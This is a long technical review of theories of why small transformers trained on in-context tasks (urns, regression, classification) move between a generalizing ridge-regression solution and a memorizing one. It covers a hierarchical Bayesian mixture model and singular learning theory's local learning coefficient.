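The weak point is γ, which Wurgaft and colleagues treat as a constant although their own derivation includes a predictor's loss in it. If each predictor's effective sample size used that predictor's own loss, the loss would cancel, because multiplying *n*_eff by *L*_Q leaves *A* · *n*^(1−α) / (1 − α) for both. The fit term would then drop out of the odds, and the simpler predictor would be favored at every *n*. The formula works only if both predictors share one effective sample size, so *L*_Q has to be a common reference loss.

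Whether that reference loss stays constant as tasks are added depends on how it is measured. For urns with eight types of ball and sequences of 128 balls, a predictor that knows the urn has an average log loss of about 1.72 nats per ball, and the generalizing predictor loses about 0.07 nats more. The memorizing predictor's loss falls between these, so its total varies by only about 4% with the number of urns. But Wurgaft and colleagues compute urn losses as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which leave out the unavoidable 1.72 nats per ball. Measured this way, the memorizing predictor loses at most 1.4 nats per sequence with four urns, and its loss approaches the generalizing predictor's roughly 9 nats as the number of urns grows. If this were the reference loss, γ would shrink roughly sixfold over this range. In a fit that holds γ constant, β could absorb such a change, so it may not measure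 the preference for simplicity alone.

The definition of the effective sample size is also loose. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the sum in its numerator as the loss the network has removed, but *L*(*n*) − *L*(∞) is the loss remaining at step *n*. Taken literally, the formula implies that when a network's loss barely falls, so that α is near zero, its effective sample size grows almost in proportion to *n*, as if it were learning efficiently. The power law is better understood as a plausible form for evidence that accumulates more and more slowly, supported mainly by fits to trained networks.

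### When memorizing takes over

The network crosses from generalizing to memorizing when η = 0. Solving for the training length gives the crossover time:

*n** = [cost(*T*) / (γ · Δ*L*(*T*))]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of the complexity penalty to the advantage quadruples the crossover time. Adding tasks raises the penalty and shrinks the advantage, and the exponent magnifies the combined effect.

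The following figures are invented, with γ set to 1. Each doubling of the task count multiplies the complexity penalty by 1.5 and the fit advantage by 0.75. The penalty would grow by this factor if the program length doubled and β were about 0.58.

| Tasks | Complexity cost | Fit advantage | Ratio | Crossover time | Weight on memorizing after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 40,000 steps | More than 0.999 |
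| 128 | 30 | 0.075 | 400 | 160,000 steps | 0.002 |
| 256 | 45 | 0.056 | 800 | 640,000 steps | Almost 0 |

If a researcher stopped every run after 100,000 steps, the network would memorize 64 tasks and generalize from 128. The weights would be equal at about 100 tasks, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks. If every run stopped after 400,000 steps instead, the threshold would be at about 200 tasks. In this example, the threshold grows with the square root of the training length.

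On this account, the threshold exists because training is finite. As with the ideal compressor, the memorizing predictor overtakes the generalizing one after enough training at any task count where its fit advantage is above zero. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the crossover time can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. The formula conflicts with the 2023 claim that longer training does not move the threshold. They also report that relative distance keeps rising even at task counts where the network still generalizes.

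### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on urns, linear regression and classification. In the classification problem, a task is one item with a fixed binary label. Each sequence contains many labelled items, all slightly distorted by noise, and ends with an unlabelled copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor compares this last item with its stored list, without using the context. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the context and copies the label of the best matches.

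The networks were small transformers that represented each item with 64 numbers and had one attention head per layer. In the main experiments, each network trained for 100,000 steps. For each configuration, the researchers trained 11 networks, doubling the task count from 4 to 4,096, and recorded their outputs at many points in training to produce a map of training length against task count. They made 72 such maps, varying the context length, task dimension and MLP width. In regression they used a noise variance of *d*/256, which for *d* = 8 is an eighth of the variance in the 2023 experiment, so the task counts in the two studies are not directly comparable.

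To estimate program length, they stripped comments and spare whitespace from each predictor's Python code and added any data the code needs, such as the table of urns. They compressed this bundle with four standard programs (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and used the smallest compressed size. They left out the PyTorch library, which both predictors rely on.

That left α, β and γ unknown. For each map, they chose the values that brought the mixture's predictions closest to the network's on 80% of the grid, and kept the other 20% for testing. The mixture closely matched the networks. Averaged over the maps, it explained 97% of the variance in their predictions in regression (R² = 0.97), matched 92% of their labels in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for urns.

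They also compared the posterior probability *p* with relative distance, which they had not used in the fitting. With *d*(*h*, G) for the distance between the network's outputs and the generalizing predictor's, and so on, relative distance is

½ · [1 + (*d*(*h*, G) − *d*(*h*, M)) / *d*(G, M)].

Its correlation with *p* was 0.99 in regression and for urns, and 0.98 in classification.

These numbers are impressive for a model with three parameters. Fitting a separate mixture weight at every point, as an earlier method did, would take more than 900 parameters for many of the maps. The numbers are weaker evidence of how well the model would predict new networks, because the test points lie on the same grid as the points used for fitting and come from the same kind of network. On most of each map, *p* and relative distance are either both close to 0 or both close to 1, so a high correlation mainly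 indicates that the model puts the boundary in the right place.

Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without α, the model predicted that networks would memorize much too early. Without β, it penalized complexity too heavily and made the switch too sharp, because the table is so large. The 81,920-bit table from the break-even example would set the prior odds against memorizing at 2^81,920 to one. Raising the program length to a power of 0.4, for example, reduces the penalty to about 92 bits.

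However, a β below 1 makes the prior too weak to stop the complex functions from outweighing the simple ones, since 2^(−*K*) is only just strong enough. This doesn't matter when comparing only two predictors. But Wurgaft and colleagues also wanted to explain why networks settle on the generalizing predictor instead of some other underfitting solution. The model cannot explain this because it excludes all the other solutions in advance.

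### Crossover times and wider networks

The model also predicts how a network changes during training. At a fixed task count, relative distance should follow an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against *n*^(1−α), and the measured curves did. Wurgaft and colleagues present a rapid change near the crossover as further confirmation, but they calculated its speed from their fitted logistic curves, so it is not a separate test.

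The crossover times are a better test of the model, which predicts that they grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. To check this on urns, Wurgaft and colleagues extended the run with 256 urns to 2 million steps and the run with 512 to 10 million, lowering the learning rate during training. The measured times did grow faster than linearly, but the last two points departed from the model's curve because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

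Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the MLP layers. Wider networks memorized at higher task counts, and the fitted β fell as width increased. They suggest that the complexity penalty may be weaker in larger networks. Because β is an exponent on a large number, small changes in it change the penalty substantially. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would cut the penalty for the 81,920-bit table from about 92 bits to 30. With α = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the crossover would come about ten times sooner.

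They describe the fall in β as exponential, but the settings listed for the main experiments include only three widths (32, 256 and 512 units), which is few for establishing the shape of a curve. The trend also doesn't explain why wider layers help. A wide layer might make a table easier to represent, or it might simply let training build one faster. Either would lower the fitted β.

### What the model leaves out

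The model's biggest limitation is that Wurgaft and colleagues refit α, β and γ for every map. The model can fill in missing points on a map and extend it to longer training, but it cannot predict the threshold for a new architecture or a new kind of task before anyone has trained networks in that setting. To do that, a theory would have to derive the three parameters from the network and the data.

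The model also excludes the start of training, so it describes how a network moves between the two solutions but not how it acquires the first. At *n* = 0 the formula favours the generalizing predictor, though an untrained network does not perform ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore find the best possible mixture of the two predictors at each point and measure the network's distance from it. They apply the model only once this distance is close to its minimum, within 10% of the range between its lowest and highest values in regression and within 20% in the other two settings. They chose these cut-offs by judgement.

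Program length failed as a measure of complexity in three classification conditions, all with 16-dimensional items. When there were few items, the two predictors had almost equal losses and compressed sizes, so the Bayesian model gave neither much of an advantage, but the networks clearly memorized. Storing a few items is apparently much easier for a transformer than learning to copy a label from the context, and the length of the Python code does not reflect this. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these conditions. This correction, in effect a fourth parameter set by hand, improved the fit, but the model still gave memorizing too little weight at some low task counts.

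Finally, the model allows only two predictors. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues compare four. Two use only how often each state occurs, and two use the transitions between states. In each pair, one predictor memorizes a list of chains and the other generalizes to any chain. The memorizing predictor that uses transitions has the lowest loss on training sequences and comes close to its best performance after about 100 states. The generalizing predictor that uses transitions needs about 10,000 states to become comparable. A network could pass through several of these solutions in turn, which a single weight cannot describe. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that adding the other predictors would be straightforward but have not tried it.

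### Two challenges from 2026

One way to test the model is to work out how much data memorizing requires in principle, as Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) did for the same urn problem in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. They call the framework of Wurgaft and colleagues phenomenological, because it describes the competition between the two predictors without deriving it from the data.

Their own calculation has no fitted parameters. Suppose that a learner has seen *B* balls in total, spread evenly over *T* urns with *m* types of ball. It has *B*/*T* balls from each urn and needs to estimate *m* − 1 proportions from them. Estimating a parameter adds about 1/(2 × number of observations) to the loss per ball, so the learner's loss exceeds that of the memorizing predictor by about

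*T* · (*m* − 1) / (2*B*) nats per ball.

A network should therefore start to memorize once the balls outnumber the urns' roughly *T* × *m* parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on fixed sets of sequences, varying the size of the set, and the networks behaved as predicted. When they plotted the loss against the number of balls per parameter, the curves for different numbers of urns and ball types coincided.

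In this calculation, the amount of data required grows linearly with the number of tasks, but the crossover times in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments grow faster than linearly. The findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Cagnetta and Christensen vary the number of distinct sequences, which the network can see repeatedly, and tune the training for each case. Wurgaft and colleagues supply new sequences at every step and count the steps.

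Together, the two studies suggest that the networks see enough evidence to favor the memorizing solution long before they adopt it. With 256 urns and eight types of ball, 1,600 sequences of 128 balls would bring an ideal learner to within about 0.004 nats per ball of the memorizing predictor, while the generalizing predictor falls short by at least 0.025. At 64 sequences per step, the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues saw that much data in 25 steps, yet the researchers scheduled 2 million steps to observe the crossover at this task count. Most of the delay must come from how slowly training builds the memorizing solution, which the exponent α describes but does not explain.

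The second challenge concerns the complexity cost, which in the fits always rises with the task count because the table gets longer. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, held the task count at 256 and changed the arrangement of the tasks. They trained 12-layer transformers on regression with the same dimension, context length and noise as in the 2023 experiment. All their sets of training vectors had a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. The sets differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, or kurtosis, which capture one way a finite sample departs from a normal distribution.

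All the networks first approached ridge regression, but those trained on ordinary random vectors then began to memorize. When the kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its usual value, memorization started later, and when it was reduced to zero, the network kept generalizing until the end of the run. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, rather than on how many there are.

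This result is hard to reconcile with a penalty based on program length. In the low-kurtosis sets, every vector appears with its mirror image, so a program could store half of the vectors and generate the rest by changing signs. Because the table is shorter than for ordinary random vectors, the model would predict earlier memorizing if the fit advantage stayed the same, but the networks memorized later. Turnbull and Simon suggest that networks learn the simple statistics of the task set first and the higher-order ones later, and that only the higher-order statistics distinguish memorizing from generalizing. In random task sets, adding tasks both lengthens the table and brings the set closer to a normal distribution. Someone who fits the model only to random sets could therefore mistake an effect of the task statistics for an effect of table length.

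### Is it Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues used "non-Bayesian" in the title of their 2023 paper because a network above the threshold departs from the memorizing predictor, which is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether the learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the full distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. If the learner starts with a preference for simple predictors, choosing ridge regression can be Bayes-optimal even though the memorizing predictor fits the training data better. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a simplicity bias and inefficient use of data.

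The two accounts agree on the facts about the networks but use different priors. Raventós and colleagues take the prior to be the list of training tasks, while Wurgaft and colleagues place a second prior over the predictors themselves. A sufficiently flexible prior could make almost any behaviour look Bayesian, so calling behaviour Bayesian tells us little by itself. Wurgaft and colleagues' claim is informative because they commit to one formula with three parameters, and that formula could have failed to fit.

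A stricter test applies to predictions within a single context. If the order of the items carries no information, as with draws from an urn, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its forecast for the next item equals its forecast for any later item, averaged over what might come in between. For example, the generalizing predictor for a coin gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips. After one flip, the probability will be 2/3 if the coin landed heads and 1/3 if tails, and the average of the two is again 1/2.

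Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models have this property. In one experiment, they gave each model the results of 50 coin flips and had it generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test. Falck and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of some models shrank more slowly with additional data than Bayesian inference requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

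This result does not carry over directly to the threshold experiments, because the models tested learned from ordinary text, in which order matters, and not from sequences whose items can be shuffled freely. But the model of Wurgaft and colleagues generally fails the martingale test when the weight *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that the memorizing predictor has stored a single coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and that *p* is 1/2. The mixture gives heads a probability of (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70 on the first flip. For the second flip, it gives 0.78 after heads and 0.62 after tails. The average of these, weighted by how likely each first flip is, comes to 0.73, whereas the test requires 0.70.

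The forecast drifts because the weight stays fixed. A full Bayesian learner would raise the memorizing predictor's weight to 0.64 after heads and lower it to 0.17 after tails, and its average forecast would remain at 0.70. A network that followed the formula exactly would therefore be Bayesian in weighing the predictors during training but not in combining them within a sequence.

Transformers often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a measurable loss instead of a refutation of the Bayesian account. The extra bits that a network needs to encode a sequence, relative to any Bayesian predictor, equal the sum of the divergences between the two sets of predictions. A network's predictions can therefore vary across individual orderings and still come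 close to Bayesian performance on average. But *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out that good average performance does not establish that a network is Bayesian.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a network's expected squared error into the uncertainty about the task that remains even for the best possible predictor and the Bayes gap, which measures how far the network is from that predictor. They prove an upper bound on the gap for a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. The part of the bound that comes from limited training data shrinks as the number of training sequences grows. Equal attention gives this architecture the required symmetry, because its output doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

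Their proof does not settle the dispute about the threshold. In their set-up, each training sequence uses a new function drawn from one of several families, so there is no fixed list of functions to memorize. With a fixed list, the memorizing predictor would be the best possible predictor on the training distribution, and a network that performed ridge regression would have a Bayes gap above zero, which is what Raventós and colleagues meant by "non-Bayesian".

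Wurgaft and colleagues compare predictions in all their measurements, but different beliefs about the task can lead to the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two regression coefficients. One prior spreads its probability smoothly and another concentrates it in separate places, but after one observation both lead to the average estimate (0.5, 0.5), so the two priors can't be distinguished by comparing average predictions.

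Aswadi and colleagues recover the prior from the network's own output. A network trained on urns generates a long sequence from an empty prompt, and the share of each type of ball in that sequence is one sample from the network's implied prior over urns. Repeating this many times reveals the whole distribution. The samples should cluster around the stored urns if the network is memorizing and cover the full range of proportions if it is generalizing. Starting from a non-empty prompt gives the posterior instead. In a test with coins, a network that had seen 5 ones and 27 zeros produced a distribution close to the correct Bayesian posterior. The method assumes that the network ignores the order of the items, which did not hold in the language models. For small transformers trained on urns, regression and Markov chains, the method reproduced both the task-diversity threshold and transience,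 so neither is merely an effect of comparing predictions.

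## The singular learning theory account

Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a predictor by how precisely a network's weights must be set to compute it. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The measure depends on the architecture, so a calculation that is short in Python can still be complex for a transformer. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues used the theory to explain why networks trained on regression generalize first and memorize later.

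### Why counting parameters fails

In classical statistics, the penalty for learning *P* parameters from *n* samples is about (*P*/2) log *n*, which is also the formula for the generalizing predictor's excess loss on a single sequence.

This penalty cannot favour one predictor over another within a given transformer, because the network has the same number of weights whether it memorizes or performs ridge regression. The penalty's derivation also assumes that any change to the parameters changes the model's predictions, which is false for neural networks. For example, if a network with weights *a* and *b* computes *y* = *a* · *b* · *x*, doubling *a* while halving *b* leaves its predictions unchanged. Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular.

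Singular learning theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of volume. Take a solution, meaning a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of it. Their volume shrinks as the tolerance ε shrinks, roughly as

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a complexity measure for deep networks. A high LLC means that the region of good weights shrinks quickly, so the solution's weights must be precise.

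With two weights and a loss of *a*² + *b*², the good region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1, half the number of weights. If the loss is just *a*², it is flat in the direction of *b*, and the good region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ and the second weight adds no complexity. A loss of *a*⁴ is even flatter near its minimum and has a λ of ¼. Dividing the tolerance by 100 shrinks the good region by a factor of 100 in the first case, 10 in the second and about 3 in the third.

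The two-weight network behaves like the second case. If the right product is 1, every point on the curve *ab* = 1 is a perfect solution, and the loss rises only when the weights move off the curve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) attributes most of the reduction in λ below *P*/2 to directions like this, along which the model's predictions stay the same.

### The free energy formula

Suppose that a Bayesian learner starts with a prior over all possible weights and updates it on *n* samples. The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of exp(−*n* · loss) over that region, weighted by the prior. The negative logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe showed that for large *n*

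free energy ≈ *n* · *L* + λ · log *n*,

where *L* is the loss at the best solution in the region and λ is its LLC.

The second term follows from the definition of the LLC. All weights near the solution share the factor exp(−*n* · *L*). Weights whose loss is higher by ε have an additional factor of exp(−*n* · ε), which is negligible once ε is much larger than 1/*n*. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−*n* · *L*) times the volume of weights within 1/*n* of the solution's loss, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula. When λ equals *P*/2, the second term is the classical penalty.

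To compare two solutions, let Δ*L* be the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss and Δλ the amount by which it raises the LLC. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log posterior odds in favour of memorizing:

η = *n* · Δ*L* − Δλ · log *n*.

Generalizing and memorizing are equally probable when *n* / log *n* = Δλ / Δ*L*. Suppose that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the LLC by 50. After 10,000 samples, the better fit contributes 100 nats in favor of memorizing, but the complexity penalty is about 460 nats, so the learner generalizes. After 100,000 samples, the fit contributes 1,000 nats and the penalty is only about 576, so the learner memorizes. The crossover is near *n* = 54,500. Adding tasks shrinks the loss gap and should widen the LLC gap. If the loss gap halves and the LLC gap doubles, the crossover moves to about 250,000 samples.

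In the free energy formula, the evidence grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity penalty grows logarithmically. The hierarchical Bayesian model has a similar structure, but its evidence grows as a power of *n* with an exponent below one, and its penalty is fixed. The crossover is therefore less sensitive to the number of tasks in the free energy formula. Quadrupling the ratio of penalty to advantage, as in the example, delays the crossover by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 16 in the hierarchical model when α is 0.5.

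The free energy formula also predicts a much more abrupt switch than usually occurs in trained networks. In the first example, the probability of memorizing rises from 5% to 95% over about 660 samples, around 1% of the number needed to reach the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting an exponent β, but the free energy formula has no adjustable exponents.

### An early test on a toy network

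The formula describes Bayesian learners, but networks learn by gradient descent. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough for them to calculate some LLCs exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. It assigns each input a direction in the plane, and in many of its solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon.

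The pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLC is 1.5 higher because the hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free (the two coordinates of the sixth direction and a bias), each of which adds ½.

According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at many values of *n* and found the switch between 600 and 700, but they never observed it when they trained the network by gradient descent. The trained networks did move through a series of other polygons, with the loss falling and the estimated LLC rising at each step.

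Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each transition during training corresponds to a transition in the Bayesian posterior. A posterior transition need not occur in training, however, because the two solutions may be far apart in weight space or separated by a region of high loss that gradient descent is unlikely to cross. Most of the transitions they saw fitted the hypothesis, and their analysis of two others was inconclusive. If the hypothesis is correct, a network that moves from ridge regression to memorizing makes a transition that the posterior also makes at some *n*, but a network may not start memorizing even when the posterior favors it.

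### Transient ridge regression

Panwar and colleagues were the first to report that networks trained on regression can learn the general solution and then lose it. They found that the effect was stronger at higher task dimensions and held across different training settings. It also appeared when each task was a family of functions instead of a single vector. They suggested that a bias towards simplicity might explain the pattern, but they did not measure the complexity of the two solutions.

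To do so, Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the same kind of regression, with *d* = 8, 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.125. Each network saw about 154 million sequences over 150,000 steps, without weight decay. The number of tasks ranged from 1 to 2^15, and one further network received a new task with every sequence. Each task set contained all the smaller ones, so every network trained on the first task. All the networks started from the same weights.

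| Tasks | Path during training | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Directly to memorizing | Memorizing |
| 6 and 8 | Partly towards ridge regression, then to memorizing | Memorizing |
| 16 to 128 | Ridge regression first, then memorizing | Memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | Ridge regression first, then partly towards memorizing | In between |
| 362 or more | Directly to ridge regression | Ridge regression |

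Within the transient range, networks trained on more tasks kept the general solution for longer. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

The upper boundary of 362 tasks is less than a tenth of the 4,096 that Panwar and colleagues found, although both studies classified networks by their final behaviour. Carroll and colleagues used shallower, wider networks and data with half the noise. Three smaller versions of their transformer showed the same overall pattern, with slightly lower thresholds.

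### Following the networks' outputs

Two networks with the same loss can make different predictions, so Carroll and colleagues tracked the predictions as well as the loss. At about 2,200 points in training, they gave every network the same 512 sequences from the shared task and recorded its 16 predictions on each sequence, which made a list of 8,192 numbers per network. They then stacked the lists from all the networks and training points into one large table.

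They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Plotting each list along the first two of these directions shows a network's training as a curve in two dimensions. The first direction mostly tracked the falling loss on the shared task. The second tracked the difference between memorizing and ridge regression, even though the researchers had not included either predictor in the analysis.

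With few tasks, the curves went straight to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks rose, they bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. Beyond the threshold, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. The third to fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second direction, because the two predictors differ most when they have seen only a few examples.

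The map's two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and principal component analysis can produce smooth curves with turning points from purely random movement, so the map warrants some caution. Carroll and colleagues regard the turning points as meaningful only because they coincide with the minima in the loss on new tasks.

### Estimating the LLC from nearby weights

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a trained transformer exactly, so Carroll and colleagues estimated it by sampling. A sampling program starts at the trained weights and wanders through nearby settings, visiting those with low loss more often. The estimate is

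LLC ≈ *s* · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights),

where *s* controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. In a precise solution, small movements raise the loss, so the estimate is high. In the earlier example with a loss of *a*², the average of *a*² over the samples is 1/(2*s*), and multiplying by *s* gives the correct value of ½. Movements in the flat direction *b* leave the loss unchanged and add nothing.

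The sampler was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards the starting point. Carroll and colleagues ran it eight times from each network, for 4,000 steps each time, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run, and set *s* to 30.

The results matched the theory's main prediction at low task counts. With very few tasks, the memorizing networks had both a lower LLC and a lower loss than ridge regression, which explains why they went directly to memorizing. Their LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the ridge value at about the task count where transience began. Beyond that count, ridge regression was simpler but less accurate than memorizing, which the theory requires for a network to adopt ridge regression first and memorize later.

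Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the memorizing networks unexpectedly levelled off. A calculation for urns by Cagnetta and Christensen indicates how much it might have risen. An ideal learner inferring the contents of *T* urns with *m* types of ball incurs a penalty of about *T*(*m* − 1)/2 · log *n*, so its learning coefficient is half the number of proportions it must learn. By the same reasoning, a table of regression vectors should contribute *T* · *d*/2, which would be 128 at 32 tasks and 512 at 128 tasks.

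Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have only partly approximated the memorizing predictor. The sampling could also explain the plateau. Only one sequence in *T* uses a given stored vector, so shifting one of its components by δ raises the average loss by only about δ²/*T*. At *s* = 30, the sampler would typically shift each component by about √(*T*/60), which is 0.7 at 32 tasks and 1.5 at 128. The components have a standard deviation of 1, so with 128 tasks the sampler could scramble most of the table, and adding more entries would hardly raise the LLC estimate. This rough calculation suggests that the estimate could plateau around this point even if the true LLC kept rising.

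If the LLC plateau is real, it weakens the explanation. Networks stayed near ridge regression several times longer with 128 tasks than with 32, and if the LLC is constant, only the shrinking loss gap is left to explain the delay.

Carroll and colleagues also tracked the estimated LLC during training. For some task counts in the transient range, it spiked at about the time the network began to move away from ridge regression, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. At higher counts within the range, the spike was weak or absent. The LLC of all the networks also fell late in training, which may have hidden any change due to memorizing. Earlier work on a similar transformer had linked such a fall to many internal weights collapsing to zero.

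### The LLC as a description length

The free energy formula resembles the two-part codes of the minimum description length principle, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves the connection. In its two-part code, the sender and receiver share a network architecture, and the sender specifies a function by choosing weights. Functions that take up a larger share of weight space get shorter codewords. For data the network can model exactly, the total message is longer than the ideal one by about λ · log *n*.

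This code measures complexity relative to the architecture. A function that many weight settings compute has a short codeword, even if its Python program would be long. The codeword's length reflects how often random weights would produce the function, which Mingard and colleagues measured in untrained networks. In the hierarchical model's prior, program length is a proxy for the total probability of the weight settings that compute a predictor. The LLC describes how this probability changes as the tolerance for error shrinks.

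The connection also implies that a network with a low LLC should tolerate cruder rounding of its weights before its loss rises by a given amount. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights at many points in training and found the coarsest rounding that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, the estimated LLC had a close linear relationship with this measure of compressibility (R² = 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints, and compression by factorizing the weight matrices gave a looser relationship.

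The absolute values are much less convincing. The estimates for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters were in the hundreds. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 means that halving the permitted error requires only 500 more bits for the entire network. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same sampling settings.

### How far to trust the estimates

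Deep linear networks, which multiply an input by a series of matrices without any nonlinear step, provide a better check because their exact LLCs are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used them to test five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD, which Carroll and colleagues used, could give accurate averages only within a narrow range of step sizes, and many runs at those settings diverged. It also consistently underestimated the LLC of the most redundant solutions. Versions that adapt the step size to each weight were more reliable and more often ranked the solutions in the right order.

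Plain SGLD can also fail without any obvious sign. In tests on a small language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that it sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values when the step size was too large, whereas one of the adaptive versions broke down visibly. Carroll and colleagues did look for a range of step sizes over which their estimates stayed stable. Their sampling runs had mostly settled, but not fully for the final networks with few tasks, which are among those used to establish the LLC of memorizing.

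Convergence proofs for SGLD provide no guarantee either, because they assume that the loss does not rise too steeply far from the solution, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Exact methods cannot yet handle real networks. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) works for any polynomial loss, but only with two parameters.

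The choice of *s* adds further uncertainty. In theory it should be *n* / log *n*, which would be about 8 million if *n* is the number of sequences in the regression experiments. Carroll and colleagues used 30, and higher values tend to make the sampling unstable. Urdshals and colleagues, citing *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), describe *s* as a dial for resolution. At low resolution, the sampler misses fine features of the data, such as the difference between a large set of random tasks and the full normal distribution.

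Two studies illustrate the practical problems. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), sampling settings calibrated on one network gave an LLC of 157 ± 57 for another. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares the same kind of sampled quantity with a separate probe of a network's internals. The two had a typical correlation of 0.75 over all of training, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.05. Two quantities that both drift in one direction during training will correlate even if neither influences the other, so a rise in the LLC alongside a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a link.

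*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes an alternative to SGLD that estimates the volume of good weights directly from a small number of samples. It also works for networks that are not at a minimum of the loss, as during most of training. Nobody appears to have applied it to memorizing and ridge regression.

### Why the formula does not give a threshold

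Even with perfect estimates of the LLC, the free energy formula would not predict where these networks stop memorizing. It fails badly in a rough calculation that treats training as Bayesian updating, with each sequence as one sample. At the end of training, *n* is about 154 million and log *n* is about 19. The LLC is at most half the number of weights, which is 1.3 million, so the complexity penalty is at most about 25 million nats.

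With 16 predictions per sequence and a noise variance of 0.125, lowering the mean squared error by δ reduces the log loss by 16 · δ / (2 · 0.125) = 64 · δ nats per sequence. Memorizing should therefore win by the end of training if it lowers the error by more than about 0.0025. At 362 tasks, it lowers the error by much more than that. After four examples, ridge regression still has an expected squared error of about 4, because the examples give no information about **w** in four of the eight directions. By then, a memorizing predictor can usually identify which of the 362 vectors generated the sequence. Averaged over the sequence, the advantage on this single prediction lowers the mean squared error by around 0.2.

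A Bayesian learner that could represent the memorizing predictor would thus have switched to it well before the end of training, yet the networks trained on 362 tasks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the formula eventually favours memorizing at every task count, and leave open why their networks did not follow it. They use the formula only by analogy, assuming that some similar trade-off between loss and LLC governs gradient descent. This would require a rule for converting training steps into an effective *n*. The hierarchical model's power law provides such a rule, though its parameters are fitted.

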